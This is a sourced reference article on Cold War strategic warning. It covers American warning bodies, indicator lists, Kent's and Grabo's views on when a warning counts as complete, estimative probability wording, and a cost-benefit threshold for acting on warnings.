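# Cold War strategic warning and the decision-maker who was expected to act on it

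## What strategic warning was and who took part in it

Strategic warning is warning of a possible attack that reaches a government early enough for its leaders to choose and carry out countermeasures. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept permanent staffs who watched the Soviet Union, China and their partners for signs of preparation for war. These staffs reported to decision-makers who could respond, such as a president, a prime minister, an allied council or a military commander. The decision-makers might call up reserves, disperse aircraft, open talks or do nothing, and they had to choose while the evidence was still incomplete.

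The producer of a warning is the analyst or agency that issues it. The consumer, or customer, is the official or commander for whom the producer writes. Many consumers only read warnings. An obligated decision-maker is a consumer who has the authority to order a response and who must, by law, office or custom, decide whether to do so.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Tactical warning is warning that an attack has begun or is about to begin, and it leaves minutes or hours to respond. In *A Watchman for All Seasons*, an article for the CIA's internal journal, Davis gives the example of the DEW Line, a chain of radar stations across the North American Arctic that would have detected approaching bombers. Such warning mainly serves the commanders who must meet the attack. Cynthia Grabo, who worked as a warning analyst for the US Defense Department for thirty years, writes in *Warning Intelligence*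 (1987) that it leaves almost no time to move defensive forces and even less for political leaders to decide what to do. Her writings are the fullest account of warning work by someone who did it.

In strategic warning, an analyst sees that an adversary is stockpiling ammunition or moving divisions and infers what the preparations are for. The judgement may come weeks or months before an attack, and it need not include a date.

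The line between strategic and tactical warning was never quite firm. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found that some writers separate them by time, others by the scale of the threat, the resources available to meet it or the seniority of the person who receives the warning. Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968, and Grabo asked whether a warning issued early that afternoon would have been strategic or tactical. By the definition above, it would have been tactical, because it left almost no time to choose and carry out a response.

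### Why warning became a separate job

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor without a declaration of war. American intelligence officers had seen signs of a coming Japanese campaign but, as Davis notes, they read them in part as pointing to Southeast Asia, which was only partly correct. Grabo describes the attack in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a textbook she wrote for analysts in the early 1970s, as one of the wartime shocks that dispelled older ideas of how wars begin. Americans now feared that another enemy would strike without a declaration of war or other conventional notice. Long-range bombers, and later missiles, meant that a second surprise attack would be more destructive.

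Specialists in warning appeared only with the Cold War. After the communist coup in Prague in February 1948, British analysts sent Washington a checklist for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany. American officials seem to have expanded it to 112 items, which the British then cut to 81, as Sayle (2025) recounts in *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*. Early in 1949 the State Department proposed a committee in which the departments would weigh such signs together. The CIA, less than two years old, resisted because it considered this its own job. An informal network of "Check List officers", two from each agency, emerged instead.

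Officials were still negotiating the charter of a proper committee when North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. Grabo judged that the invasion took the intelligence agencies largely by surprise, and policy-makers even more so. Davis points out, however, that analysts had warned repeatedly about North Korean intentions over the previous year, and that similar military activity north of the border had always turned out to be preparation for manoeuvres. Grabo also recalls a meeting at which someone said that analysts using lists of warning signs had forecast the attack correctly, and a newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, because no one had believed them.

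A joint committee was a sensible way to deal with evidence scattered among several agencies, but it was less help with readers who had grown used to warnings of events that never happened.

### Indicators and indicator lists

An indicator is an activity, such as the call-up of reservists, that analysts have listed in advance as a likely sign of preparation for attack. Warning analysts distinguished it from an indication, which is evidence that the activity is taking place, such as a report that a particular Soviet division has called up its reservists.

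Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, written for the CIA's journal while the system was running, describes the indicator lists. Analysts drew on what any country must do before a war and on what they knew of Soviet practice. They sorted these actions into four stages, from long-range military build-up to steps that might immediately precede an attack. Separate lists, finished or planned, covered the bomber force, civil defence, military medicine and other fields. One was for embassy staff in Moscow to keep in mind on their ordinary rounds. For example, closed subway stations and fire engines missing from their usual places might support a suspicion that the city was making late civil-defence preparations.

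Davis illustrates the use of an indicator list with an invented case. A large power, Great Frusina, threatens a small neighbour that has a defence treaty with the United States. The political analyst takes the threat as an attempt to win support at home, and the military analyst counts the units exercising near the border. The warning analyst has to consider whether the quarrel is cover for a surprise attack on the United States, and checks how many Frusinian submarines are outside their normal area, what state the heavy bombers are in, and whether anyone has begun crating art treasures and moving them out of the capital. The neighbour has no bombers or missiles that could reach the capital, so moving the art would suggest that the Frusinians fear American retaliation. A single abnormal finding may mean little, but several at once would lead the analyst to look hard for the intention behind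 them.

The method had known limits. Even a large mobilisation involves only a fraction of the actions on a full list, and Grabo warned that intelligence collectors would see only a fraction of those. She added that ticking off items had never produced a warning and never would. The division into stages also proved unreliable. Some Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for more than three months, so a step that looked like the last before an attack could come months ahead of it.

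Attempts to mechanise the lists still left somebody to judge Soviet intentions. At the US Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, intelligence staff plugged each indication into a wall board beside the matching indicator, whose colour changed from yellow to red to black as the plugs accumulated. G. G. Crean, who chaired Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, inspected the board in March 1954. Sayle reports that Crean objected that the whole board might turn black and no war follow, because it could not show what Soviet leaders intended.

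### The American warning bodies

In December 1950 the Intelligence Advisory Committee, which brought together the American intelligence agencies, authorised the Watch Committee. According to a memorandum from that month, since released by the CIA, the Watch Committee's mission was to "collect, evaluate, analyze, and report indications of Soviet-Communist intentions of hostile action". Senior officers from the main agencies sat on it. It replaced an earlier watch group and an Army-led committee on indications, and it lasted until 1975.

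At first the committee had no adequate full-time staff. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, told the National Security Council in August 1954 that his people were setting up an indications centre under the committee. This became the National Indications Center. It opened with about twenty people and had 25 when Patton described it, most of them colonels or naval captains on loan from the agencies. An intelligence officer was on duty at all hours. The National Security Council also agreed to tell the committee about significant American military and diplomatic moves. CIA officials had argued that watchers who did not know what their own side was doing would misread the Soviet reaction and raise false alarms.

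There was reason for haste because the expected warning time was shrinking. According to Sayle, a 1954 intelligence estimate put the likely warning of a full-scale Soviet attack at thirty days to six months if the Soviet Union mobilised first. The estimators thought that by 1957 it might be a few hours, or no more than radar could give.

The committee worked to a weekly timetable. Staff in the Center and the agencies screened reports from Friday to Monday, and on Tuesday each agency held its own preparatory meeting. On Wednesday morning the committee met to review the evidence for two or three hours and draft its conclusions. Members cleared these with their chiefs the same afternoon and sent them to officials in Washington and abroad, and a printed report followed on Friday. Patton conceded that the procedure was ponderous but defended it as practice, arguing that people who argued over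 small matters every week could agree quickly on a large one. Conclusions sometimes reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was called to meet.

Around this centre, the agencies built their own watch centres, where officers monitored incoming reports day and night and alerted analysts to anything abnormal. The large military commands overseas had their own versions of the Watch Committee, which answered to the local commander and sent their reports to Washington.

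Every intelligence analyst was supposed to notice signs of war, and whether warning also needed specialists remained in dispute. Grabo argued for a separate staff because analysts who write the daily reports are overwhelmed with new material during a crisis, just when an odd item from two months earlier may have become important. By the early 1970s officials were calling the Center, which was such a staff, isolated and obsolete, and a CIA paper blamed the blandness of the committee's report on compromise wording that hid disagreements between agencies, according to Marchio (2026), in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*. The CIA's *Addition to Proposed Draft Terms of Reference Watch Committee of the IAC*, written for the 1954 rules, had already provided that differences members could not readily reconcile would appear in the report as opposing views.

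Because the agencies had failed to warn of the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, replaced both the committee and the Center in March 1975 with a Special Assistant for Strategic Warning and a planned staff of ten analysts in the Pentagon. He wanted a small group, free of daily reporting, to take a second look at the most serious military threats. Further criticism, especially over the revolution in Iran, led to the creation of the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning in 1979. The officer was to warn of any event of major importance to American security, not only military attack. A new National Warning Staff took over the supporting work in 1982. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished both the post and the staff in 2011.

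| Body | Years | Reported to |
|---|---|---|
| Watch Committee | 1950–1975 | The heads of the intelligence agencies, meeting as the Intelligence Advisory Committee and later as the US Intelligence Board; its conclusions then went to the White House and other officials |
| National Indications Center | 1954–1975 | The Watch Committee |
| Watch centres in agencies and commands | From the early 1950s | Their own agency or commander |
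| Special Assistant for Strategic Warning, with the Strategic Warning Staff | From 1975 (staff until 1982) | The Director of Central Intelligence, who could notify the president and the National Security Council |
| National Intelligence Officer for Warning | 1979–2011 | The Director of Central Intelligence, and later the Director of National Intelligence |

Britain had a smaller apparatus for warning. Its Joint Intelligence Committee, where the intelligence services and the main departments of state agreed their assessments, provided warning as part of its general work. From 1950 it issued a weekly review of events around the Soviet perimeter, mainly to identify signs of preparation for war. Critics, some of them in Washington, repeatedly accused the committee of warning badly.

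### The consumers

The president headed the American system and, as commander-in-chief, could order forces to a higher level of DEFCON, the scale of American military readiness. He discussed the choices with the secretaries of state and defence and other senior officials in the National Security Council. The president and the Council depended on one official, the Director of Central Intelligence, to bring them warnings from the warning staff. Under Colby's 1975 rules, the Special Assistant sent a warning notice to the Director, who then told the president and the Council or took whatever other action he thought necessary. Grabo held that a warning was useless until the decision-maker had received it, knew that he had been warned and trusted the source enough to act.

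Military commanders were the other large group of readers. Marchio's list of those who followed the Strategic Warning Staff's monthly report in 1975 includes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the headquarters responsible for North American air defence, the Pacific air forces and NATO's forces in Europe. The chairman was the president's senior military adviser and commanded no forces in the field, so he could respond to a warning only by giving advice. A theatre commander, by contrast, could put units on alert within his existing authority.

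The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's senior commander on the continent, would have had to fight the opening battle. But the NATO alert stages that would have readied the forces for it depended in part on the consent of member governments, which took decisions together in the North Atlantic Council. NATO also relied on its members for intelligence. The U.S. National Security Council's *Channels for Transmission of Warning of Attack* (1951) provided that, when time was vital, American warnings of imminent war would go through existing intelligence channels to NATO's major commands and to its Standing Group, a small military body of American, British and French officers.

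A government could have to decide before it had seen the evidence. Crean raised this problem in 1954 over North American air defence, where the Canadian and American commands were linked. He feared that the American command in Colorado Springs might call an alert without his committee in Ottawa receiving the intelligence behind it, and he wanted Canada to make its own assessment before its units prepared for combat.

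## When a warning counts as complete

Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, taught that sending a warning does not complete it. His office wrote the intelligence agencies' joint forecasts for the president and his advisers. After retiring, he lectured to CIA and Defense Department analysts between 1971 and 1973, and his pencilled notes survive at Yale University. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (2003), by Jack Davis, who had served under Kent in the 1960s, includes long extracts from the notes.

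In the notes, the producer of a warning is the Warner and the consumer is the Warnee. Kent joked, "Warning is like love, it takes two to make it." There has been no warning until the Warner has warned and the Warnee "hears, believes, and acts".

### What counts as acting

In notes for his farewell speech in 1967, Kent listed three ways a warning can fall short. There is no warning if the official does not read the assessment, if he reads it but does not believe it, or if he believes it but does not fully absorb it. In the last case, which is the least obvious, an official may agree that a coup is likely and carry on exactly as before.

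An official did not have to do much to accept a warning. According to Jack Davis, he had at least to acknowledge it and call his colleagues to a meeting about it. The 1971 lecture notes set a slightly higher standard, "some very speedy contingency planning", which in Washington meant meetings, drafts and cables. Kent estimated that even a minor crisis in a small African or Latin American republic might take up the time of 100 officers.

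Neither version requires troops to move, and a meeting that ended in a decision to wait would seem to satisfy Kent. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found that older writers mostly expected a warning to prompt action, while intelligence officers working today overwhelmingly expect it to prompt a decision, which may be to do nothing. But an analyst who must persuade an official to act is pressing for a policy, and intelligence officers are meant to leave policy to others. Proctor suggests that the older view came from writing about surprise attack and the Soviet threat, where a more forceful idea of warning made sense. The decision test fits an obligated decision-maker better, since he owes a choice. But it lets an official who ignored a warning claim later that he chose to wait, and Kent's meeting is useful here because it leaves witnesses.

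Richard Betts distinguished warning from response. In a passage of *Surprise Attack* (1982) reprinted for students by OLLI, an adult-education institute at George Mason University, he defines warning as evidence filtered through perception and response as action to counter an attack, and adds that warning without response is useless. If an official ignores a sound report, Betts would say that he was warned and failed to respond, while Kent would say that the warning was never complete. Both views lead to the same practical advice, but Kent's wording makes it easier to blame the analyst for an official's inaction. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the practice of sorting warnings into successes and failures. Kent's list also implies degrees, because an official who believes a report and does nothing has completed more of it than one who never opened the report.

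Kent left out a Soviet military attack, the case for which the American warning system existed. He said that this danger had no equal and that full-time bodies, the interagency committee and its indications centre, already watched for it. He was thinking of events such as the Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, a war between India and Pakistan, or an economic crisis. His account of officials who disregard warnings is therefore weak evidence of how a president would have treated a warning of Soviet attack. William Colby, as Director of Central Intelligence, observed in the CIA's *Intelligence Warning* (1974), a memorandum to a National Security Council committee, that the Watch Committee had had little occasion to produce such warnings.

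### Why each side distrusted the other

In Kent's description, the Warner tries to watch the whole world. He warns of events that seem important, likely and the right distance away in time, since this afternoon is too late and next year is too early. In marginal cases, where the facts do not settle the matter, the analyst tends to warn too often because he fears failing to warn of an important event. Analysts also miss some events altogether. Kent's examples were the 1958 coup in Iraq, the Berlin Wall in 1961 and the 1965 coup in Indonesia.

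The Warnee knows all this. He is "no dope", Kent told his students, and he already has a full-time job. He also has his own supply of intelligence, because collectors are proud of their finds and pass them round before any analyst has weighed them. Kent thought this turned policy officials into junior intelligence officers, some of them rather good, who judged for themselves what deserved a warning. These officials dreaded being caught unprepared as much as anyone, but getting ready demanded far more of them than warning demanded of an analyst.

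The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* makes a similar point about incentives. An official who acts on a false warning suffers visible, personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one is spread across predecessors, colleagues and the institution. This is plausible for most of the events Kent had in mind, but less so after a disaster on the scale of Pearl Harbor, when investigators look for individuals to blame.

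Analysts knew that hints would not move an official and that they could jolt him by claiming more than their evidence supported. Kent said that they seldom exaggerated in this way, and for good reason: "It ain't honest. It ain't prudent." Officials trusted analysts less after every false alarm. If that made analysts keep quiet before a real event, their credibility might never recover. Kent wrote in his first draft that "we are in luck" if warning ever works, but later decided that things were not quite so bad. He suggested that analysts avoid overloading officials, that officials try not to grow callous and, above all, that the two talk more.

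### Grabo's rule

Cynthia Grabo, who worked for the bodies that Kent had set aside, reached much the same standard. She called it an axiom that the policy-maker "must know that he has been warned". The rule was a response to agencies that, after a crisis, would comb their old publications for ominous phrases to prove they had seen it coming. These phrases were often buried in long factual reports, where an official with time for one paragraph would never have found them. Grabo quotes the reply such an official would give: "Well, you did not say it often enough, or loud enough." She thought he had a point and told analysts to repeat their warnings.

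*On Warning*, by another writer in the CIA's journal, is less patient with intelligence consumers. It complains that many people think intelligence has failed if even a "mildly interesting" event occurs anywhere without a warning that stuck in consumers' minds. Repeating a warning may make it stick, but is also likely to produce the callousness that worried Kent.

One way round this was a document used only for warnings. In his 1974 memorandum Colby complained that officials had gone "unwarned, in any explicit sense", of many critical developments, and had to find for themselves what mattered in a mass of publications. Afterwards the producers could usually show that they had forecast the event somewhere. Colby's answer was the Alert Memorandum, which the Director issued to senior policy-makers on behalf of all the agencies. *National Intelligence Warning*, an article in a journal of the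 National Security Agency, the American code-breaking and eavesdropping service, reports that the agencies produced some 24 between September 1974 and August 1976, then none for more than two years, and about 23 more after November 1978. It calls many of the later ones remarkably accurate and concludes that the memorandum had achieved its purpose, though Kent would have wanted to know what the readers did.

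Grabo's main example is the Chinese intervention in the Korean War. American intelligence first detected Chinese forces in Korea on about 26 October 1950. On 15 November the interagency committee issued a judgement that she considered a substantial warning of major intervention, though it could have been louder or clearer. When the great Chinese offensive began on 26 November, no one had ordered a halt to the advance towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, or prepared defences against a large attack. Nobody could say, then or later, who had read the judgement or how many had believed it. Grabo thinks this inaction is why people remember the episode as a great intelligence failure. She adds that a single staff officer could have changed the course of events by convincing General MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces. That may be true, but MacArthur would have been hard to convince.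 He and President Truman had both arrived at their October meeting on Wake Island with assessments that China was unlikely to intervene.

Grabo did not demand action after every warning. The invasion of Czechoslovakia required no military response from NATO. In her later monograph, she also grants that a decision-maker may have compelling reasons to hold back when his analysts want him to act. Mobilisation is expensive and frightens the public, and it may provoke an attack that the adversary had not yet decided to make. Where the danger is nuclear war, he could fear starting it more than being taken by surprise.

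### How close warners should stand to policy

Kent's plea for more talk touched on a debate that began with his book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). Jack Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* sets out the two positions. Kent wanted analysts to seek constant guidance from officials about what they needed, but to work in a separate organisation so that a policy-making boss could not bend their conclusions. He had personal reasons for wanting the separation. In 1946 the State Department had scattered his research staff among its policy bureaux, and he had resigned. He conceded that being too far from policy was the greater danger, but thought that absorbing the analysts into policy offices might destroy intelligence analysis itself. He believed they should stand behind the policy-makers "with the book open at the right page" and analyse possible courses of action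 only on request, without recommending one.

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had run the Latin American branch of the early CIA's research office, reviewed the book that same year. He accused Kent and official Washington of a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction". In his view, they treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, and the analyst's job as reading it out. Kendall wanted analysts to tell elected leaders what the United States could influence. For example, analysts should identify the factors that would decide whether and when General de Gaulle took power in France, and explain how outside action might affect them, instead of predicting that he would take power in six months. Kendall also objected that Kent's analysts would serve planners in the middle of the bureaucracy, and that they could hardly inform foreign policy decisions while treating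 American politics as outside their job.

Under Kent's approach, a warning analyst reports that an attack is likely and leaves the official to ask what can be done about it. Kendall's approach has the analyst start with what can be done, which gives the official something definite to decide but also gives the analyst a stake in the answer.

Jack Davis found too little evidence to say that Kent and Kendall ever had a real debate. Kent thanked Kendall for reading the manuscript and apparently ignored Kendall's criticism, and few people at the time shared Kendall's views. Most CIA analysts in the 1960s and 1970s kept their distance from policy officials. Kent had also grown warier of close contact, and told one colleague that analysts who went "downtown" would "begin to serve power rather than truth". When Robert Gates, the head of CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, tried to bring analysts closer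 to policy officials, experienced officers on Davis's training course cited Kent to argue against him.

Kent's lectures also contain an argument against closeness between analysts and officials. When the two groups already agree about what an adversary will do, neither properly tests that opinion against new evidence. He counted the misjudgement of Soviet intentions before the Cuban missile crisis as an example. Closer relations may make officials more willing to believe a warning while making it less likely that anyone will issue one.

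Jack Davis still favoured close ties between analysts and policy officials. In a paper on strategic warning written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Davis (2003) proposed making warning a responsibility of the whole government, not just the intelligence agencies. The officials who would have to order and pay for any defences would take part from the beginning, helping to divide up the analysts' time, choose the subjects, settle the methods, and select and monitor the indicators. If the evidence then crossed the agreed threshold, they would recognise their own reasoning in the warning. Analysts could compare the costs and benefits of possible responses, but the officials would choose among them.

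Jack Davis thought the September 11 attacks showed the need to involve officials in warning analysis. As he read the public record, the agencies had given strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack in the United States, and officials had received and believed it, but the government had not taken measures to match. This fits Kent's description of a warning that is believed but not taken aboard. Davis suspected that officials would have committed themselves more fully to a conclusion they had helped to reach. His guess is reasonable, though he based it on one case soon after the event.

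His model was Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials work alongside intelligence officers. He admitted that he might be romanticising it, and that officials might dominate the analysts, as he thought the American record on Vietnam and Central America showed. He offered little protection against this beyond demanding that leaders on both sides tolerate no abuses. His scheme would give officials a stake in the warning, but it would not require any of them to make a decision.

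### Where the duty to act came from

American directives put the duties of warning on the people who gave it. *Strategic Warning* (1975), issued by Colby as Director of Central Intelligence, set out what the Director had to do with a warning notice. *National Intelligence Warning* (1979), also a Director's directive, made every intelligence organisation responsible for detecting threatening developments and reporting them promptly. When time was short, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning could go straight to the president. The 1979 directive defined warning as the agencies' efforts to keep the president, the Council and the armed forces from being surprised. It gave the president no duties, and hardly could have, because the Director who signed it worked for him. It cited an executive order and Section 102 of the National Security Act of 1947, the section that created the CIA, as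 its legal authority.

The president's constitutional office came closer to imposing a duty. In *The Prize Cases* (1863), which arose from Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, the Supreme Court held that if a foreign nation invades, the president is "not only authorized but bound to resist force by force" and need not wait for Congress. But this duty begins with the invasion, while strategic warning arrives when the enemy is still preparing and may not have decided to attack. One could argue that a duty to resist implies a duty to prepare, but the passage does not say so.

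The military was held to a stricter standard than the president. Eleven days after Pearl Harbor, a commission of inquiry began work under an order from President Roosevelt. According to its report, which the U.S. Senate printed in 1942, its task was to find out whether "derelictions of duty or errors of judgment" by Army or Navy personnel had contributed to the Japanese success. A commander could be derelict because he had orders and a place to defend. The commission had no instruction to judge the president or his cabinet. A joint committee of Congress did examine their conduct, but its members disagreed in 1946. Time magazine reported that the Democratic majority blamed the military and found no fault with the administration, while two Republican senators also blamed Roosevelt and three of his cabinet secretaries. Party loyalty explains some of the disagreement, but so does the lack of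 any text setting out what a president had to do when warned.

Custom filled part of the gap, though a custom of this kind lasts only as long as the president wants it. Under President Eisenhower, the National Security Council held regular, planned meetings, and the briefing books for them took account of the agencies' joint forecasts. Officials who had to speak in front of the president had good reason to read them. President Kennedy worked less formally. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, compared Eisenhower's system to American football, with a play for the analysts in every huddle, and Kennedy's to basketball, where the players never stop moving. According to Davis, the White House bypassed analysts' judgements much more often under President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser.

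None of these American texts required a president to make a decision in response to a strategic warning. Intelligence officers had to inform him, and once an invasion had begun he had to fight it. Before that, he was an obligated decision-maker because only he could give certain orders and because everyone expected him to make up his mind. This may be sensible, because if analysts tend to warn too often, a law requiring a formal presidential decision on every warning would let them control his schedule.

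### Five questions for any warning arrangement

The list below is this reference's own summary. Kent, Grabo and Jack Davis drew up no such list, though their arguments lie behind it.

1. **Is the recipient named?** A warning to "policy-makers" in general lets each of them assume that another is dealing with it. The 1979 directive named the president and the National Security Council.
2. **Can he be reached?** The producer needs a quick route to him, and some way to confirm that he knows he has been warned. After the November 1950 judgement on China, nobody could establish even who had read it.
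3. **Can he order a response?** MacArthur could have halted his advance. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who also received warnings, could only advise.
4. **Must he decide?** A decision to wait counts, provided that he actually makes it. For American presidents this duty rested on office and custom.
5. **Are measures ready?** If planning starts only when the warning arrives, it may use up the time that the warning gained. Jack Davis cites scholars who argue that a well-prepared government with no warning of a particular attack can limit the damage better than an unprepared government that has been told it is coming.

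## Wording a warning and setting the threshold for action

An official who receives a warning needs to know how likely the attack is, how much damage it could do, how soon it might come and how good the evidence is. The producer must put all of this into words, often for a reader who will spend only a minute or two on it. The official must then judge whether the danger justifies a response. He may judge wrongly simply because he took "possible" or "unlikely" to mean something the producer did not intend.

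### The 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies had to estimate whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, whose communist leader, Tito, had broken with Stalin three years earlier. According to the resulting estimate, the CIA's *NIE-29*, Moscow wanted to replace Tito with a subservient government, but his regime was stable and attempts to subvert it had failed. The estimate concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

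A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent recounted in his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the Board had only seemed to agree on the earlier ones too.

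No invasion came, but that does not show whose estimate of the odds was best, because an event with a 65% chance does not happen about a third of the time.

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then saw that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. In their second attempt, they started from the odds and defined five bands: almost certain (about 93%), probable (75%), chances about even (50%), probably not (30%) and almost certainly not (7%). Each band had a margin of 5 to 12 points on either side. They reserved "possible" for important dangers whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it. Kent hoped that the bare word would prompt officials to make contingency plans, provided that analysts had not raised so many trivial possibilities that officials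 stopped paying attention.

Kent saw a flaw in the lower half of his own table. A 30% chance of something grave is important, yet "unlikely" would probably sound more reassuring than the analyst meant. He advised using a few more words in such cases. He also told readers to consider the chance that the event would happen. If analysts wrote that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, they meant that there was about one chance in four that he would.

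Some colleagues laughed at the table. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that it gave language a bogus precision. He admitted that they had one good argument, which was that many readers were poets too and would miss an exact meaning however carefully the analyst expressed it.

A survey from the same period partly supports them. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents chose odds within ten points of the most common answer. "Probably" and "almost certainly" easily met that threshold, but "serious possibility" did not, with answers spread mainly between 25% and 95%. Policy officers generally gave lower odds than analysts, which fits Kent's story. For "serious possibility", however, their most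 common answer was higher than the analysts', at 70% against 60%, so analysts could not have solved the problem simply by wording everything more strongly.

### Experiments on readers

*Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown, Kelly and colleagues, 1977) describes an experiment that NATO intelligence analysts ran in the 1970s on 23 officers, ranging from squadron leader to lieutenant general. The officers read sentences that differed only in how they expressed the likelihood of an event, such as a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and wrote down the percentage they would attach to each. They knew Kent's scale but did not follow it. They largely agreed about "better than even", but their percentages for most other phrases varied enormously.

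Twenty-three is a small sample, but the handbook also describes a misunderstanding between two colleagues. An analyst had written that a cease-fire was holding but "could be broken within a week", meaning a 30% chance. The colleague who had helped prepare the sentence thought it meant 80%, and both had believed they agreed.

Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions of probability and found broad agreement on what most of them meant, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). The notable exception was "possible". Kent wanted that word to carry no odds, but readers evidently assign it odds of their own.

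Official definitions have not removed the variation. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets to judge how likely each person on a chart was to belong to an insurgent group. The links on the chart were either labelled with a British or American standard phrase or drawn as lines whose darkness or thickness showed the probability. Participants followed the intended probability better with words than with thickness, but no better than with darkness. Their estimates varied widely in every format, and they did not fully follow the official meanings of the words. Dhami and colleagues also cite research in which analysts took phrases meant for chances below 10% to mean much higher ones. Kent had feared the opposite error, so a producer who writes "highly unlikely" cannot be sure whether the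 reader will take the chance to be higher or lower than intended.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review article, cites experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the consequences were worse, even when the events were equally common. An official who reads a warning this way, and then considers the severity of the attack when deciding whether to respond, counts that severity twice.

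A percentage avoids most of these misunderstandings, but it may be a bad estimate. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and those they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. The officials were about as overconfident in words as in numbers, and two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. They were giving quick answers to survey questions, mostly about current facts, and considered intelligence work may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident.

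The firmness of a judgement is separate from its probability. An analyst may put the chance of attack at 30% because excellent sources support that figure, or because he has little to go on. Intelligence agencies now express the difference as a level of confidence, but Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, warns that decision-makers may misread how confidence relates to probability. An official who must decide at once has reason to treat both 30% estimates alike. If he has time, low confidence is a reason to look for more evidence first. After a critical review in 1971, Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, conceded that the agencies had sometimes failed to acknowledge uncertainty explicitly, but added that "for this consumers seldom show gratitude" (quoted in a CIA history).

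### Deriving the threshold

Barclay and colleagues set out a general method for deciding under uncertainty. The official lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the best total. Decisions and Designs, the firm where they worked, also studied how NATO would respond to an impending attack.

In the simplest case an official can either respond or do nothing. Let *p* be the probability of attack and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. Let *B* be the loss that a response averts if the attack is real, after subtracting what the response itself costs. Compared with doing nothing, responding gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth doing when

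*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the threshold for action. The table gives this threshold for several values, along with the phrase from Kent's scale that covers each probability.

| Loss averted (*B*) compared with cost of a false alarm (*C*) | Respond if the probability exceeds | Kent's phrase |
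|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 90% | Almost certain |
| Equal | 50% | Chances about even |
| 3 times | 25% | Probably not |
| 9 times | 10% | Almost certainly not |
| 99 times | 1% | None (below his lowest band) |

Officials should therefore act on many warnings of attacks that an analyst would correctly call unlikely. When the stakes are very high, the probabilities that matter most fall within Kent's lowest band or below it, so an analyst would describe a 3% chance and an 11% chance to the official in the same words.

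Grabo thought that if analysts in early December 1941 had put the probability of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10%, their judgement would probably have led to the dispersal of the fleet. Dispersal makes sense at 10% only if *C*/(*B* + *C*) is no more than 0.1, so the benefit of a timely dispersal (*B*) must be at least nine times the harm of a needless one (*C*). If a needless dispersal would have done as much harm, in fuel and lost training, as the loss of one destroyer, a timely one had to save the equivalent of at least nine destroyers.

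The attack sank or damaged about twenty ships and killed more than 2,400 Americans, but *B* includes only the losses that dispersal would have prevented. The Navy raised and repaired several ships that had sunk in the shallow harbour, and could not have done so if Japanese aircraft had sunk them in the open ocean. A ratio of nine to one still seems plausible. Less burdensome measures would have had a lower threshold, and Grabo believed that the Americans could have avoided the disaster by making full use of their reconnaissance aircraft to search for the Japanese force.

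The expected date matters because a long alert costs more than a short one. Suppose each day of alert costs one unit, and analysts see a 10% chance of attack within the next thirty days. Staying ready for all thirty days would cost thirty units if no attack came, so the alert would have to avert a loss of at least 270 units to be worthwhile. A narrower range of dates would make the decision easier, but analysts can seldom give one. Grabo explains that troop movements, which are the easiest preparations to see, may finish well before the troops' supplies are ready. Bad weather, late units or a last attempt at diplomacy can then delay the attack for weeks.

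The calculation also assumes that a response leaves the chance of attack unchanged, but a visible alert may deter the enemy or provoke him. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alert would prevent a quarter of the damage from a coming war but has a 2% chance of starting a war that otherwise wouldn't happen. As fractions of the total damage from a war, *B* is 0.25 and *C* is 0.02, ignoring the ordinary expense of the alert, and the threshold is about 7%. If the chance of provoking war is 10%, the threshold rises to about 29%. Two officials who disagree about an alert may therefore be disagreeing about how the enemy would react to it.

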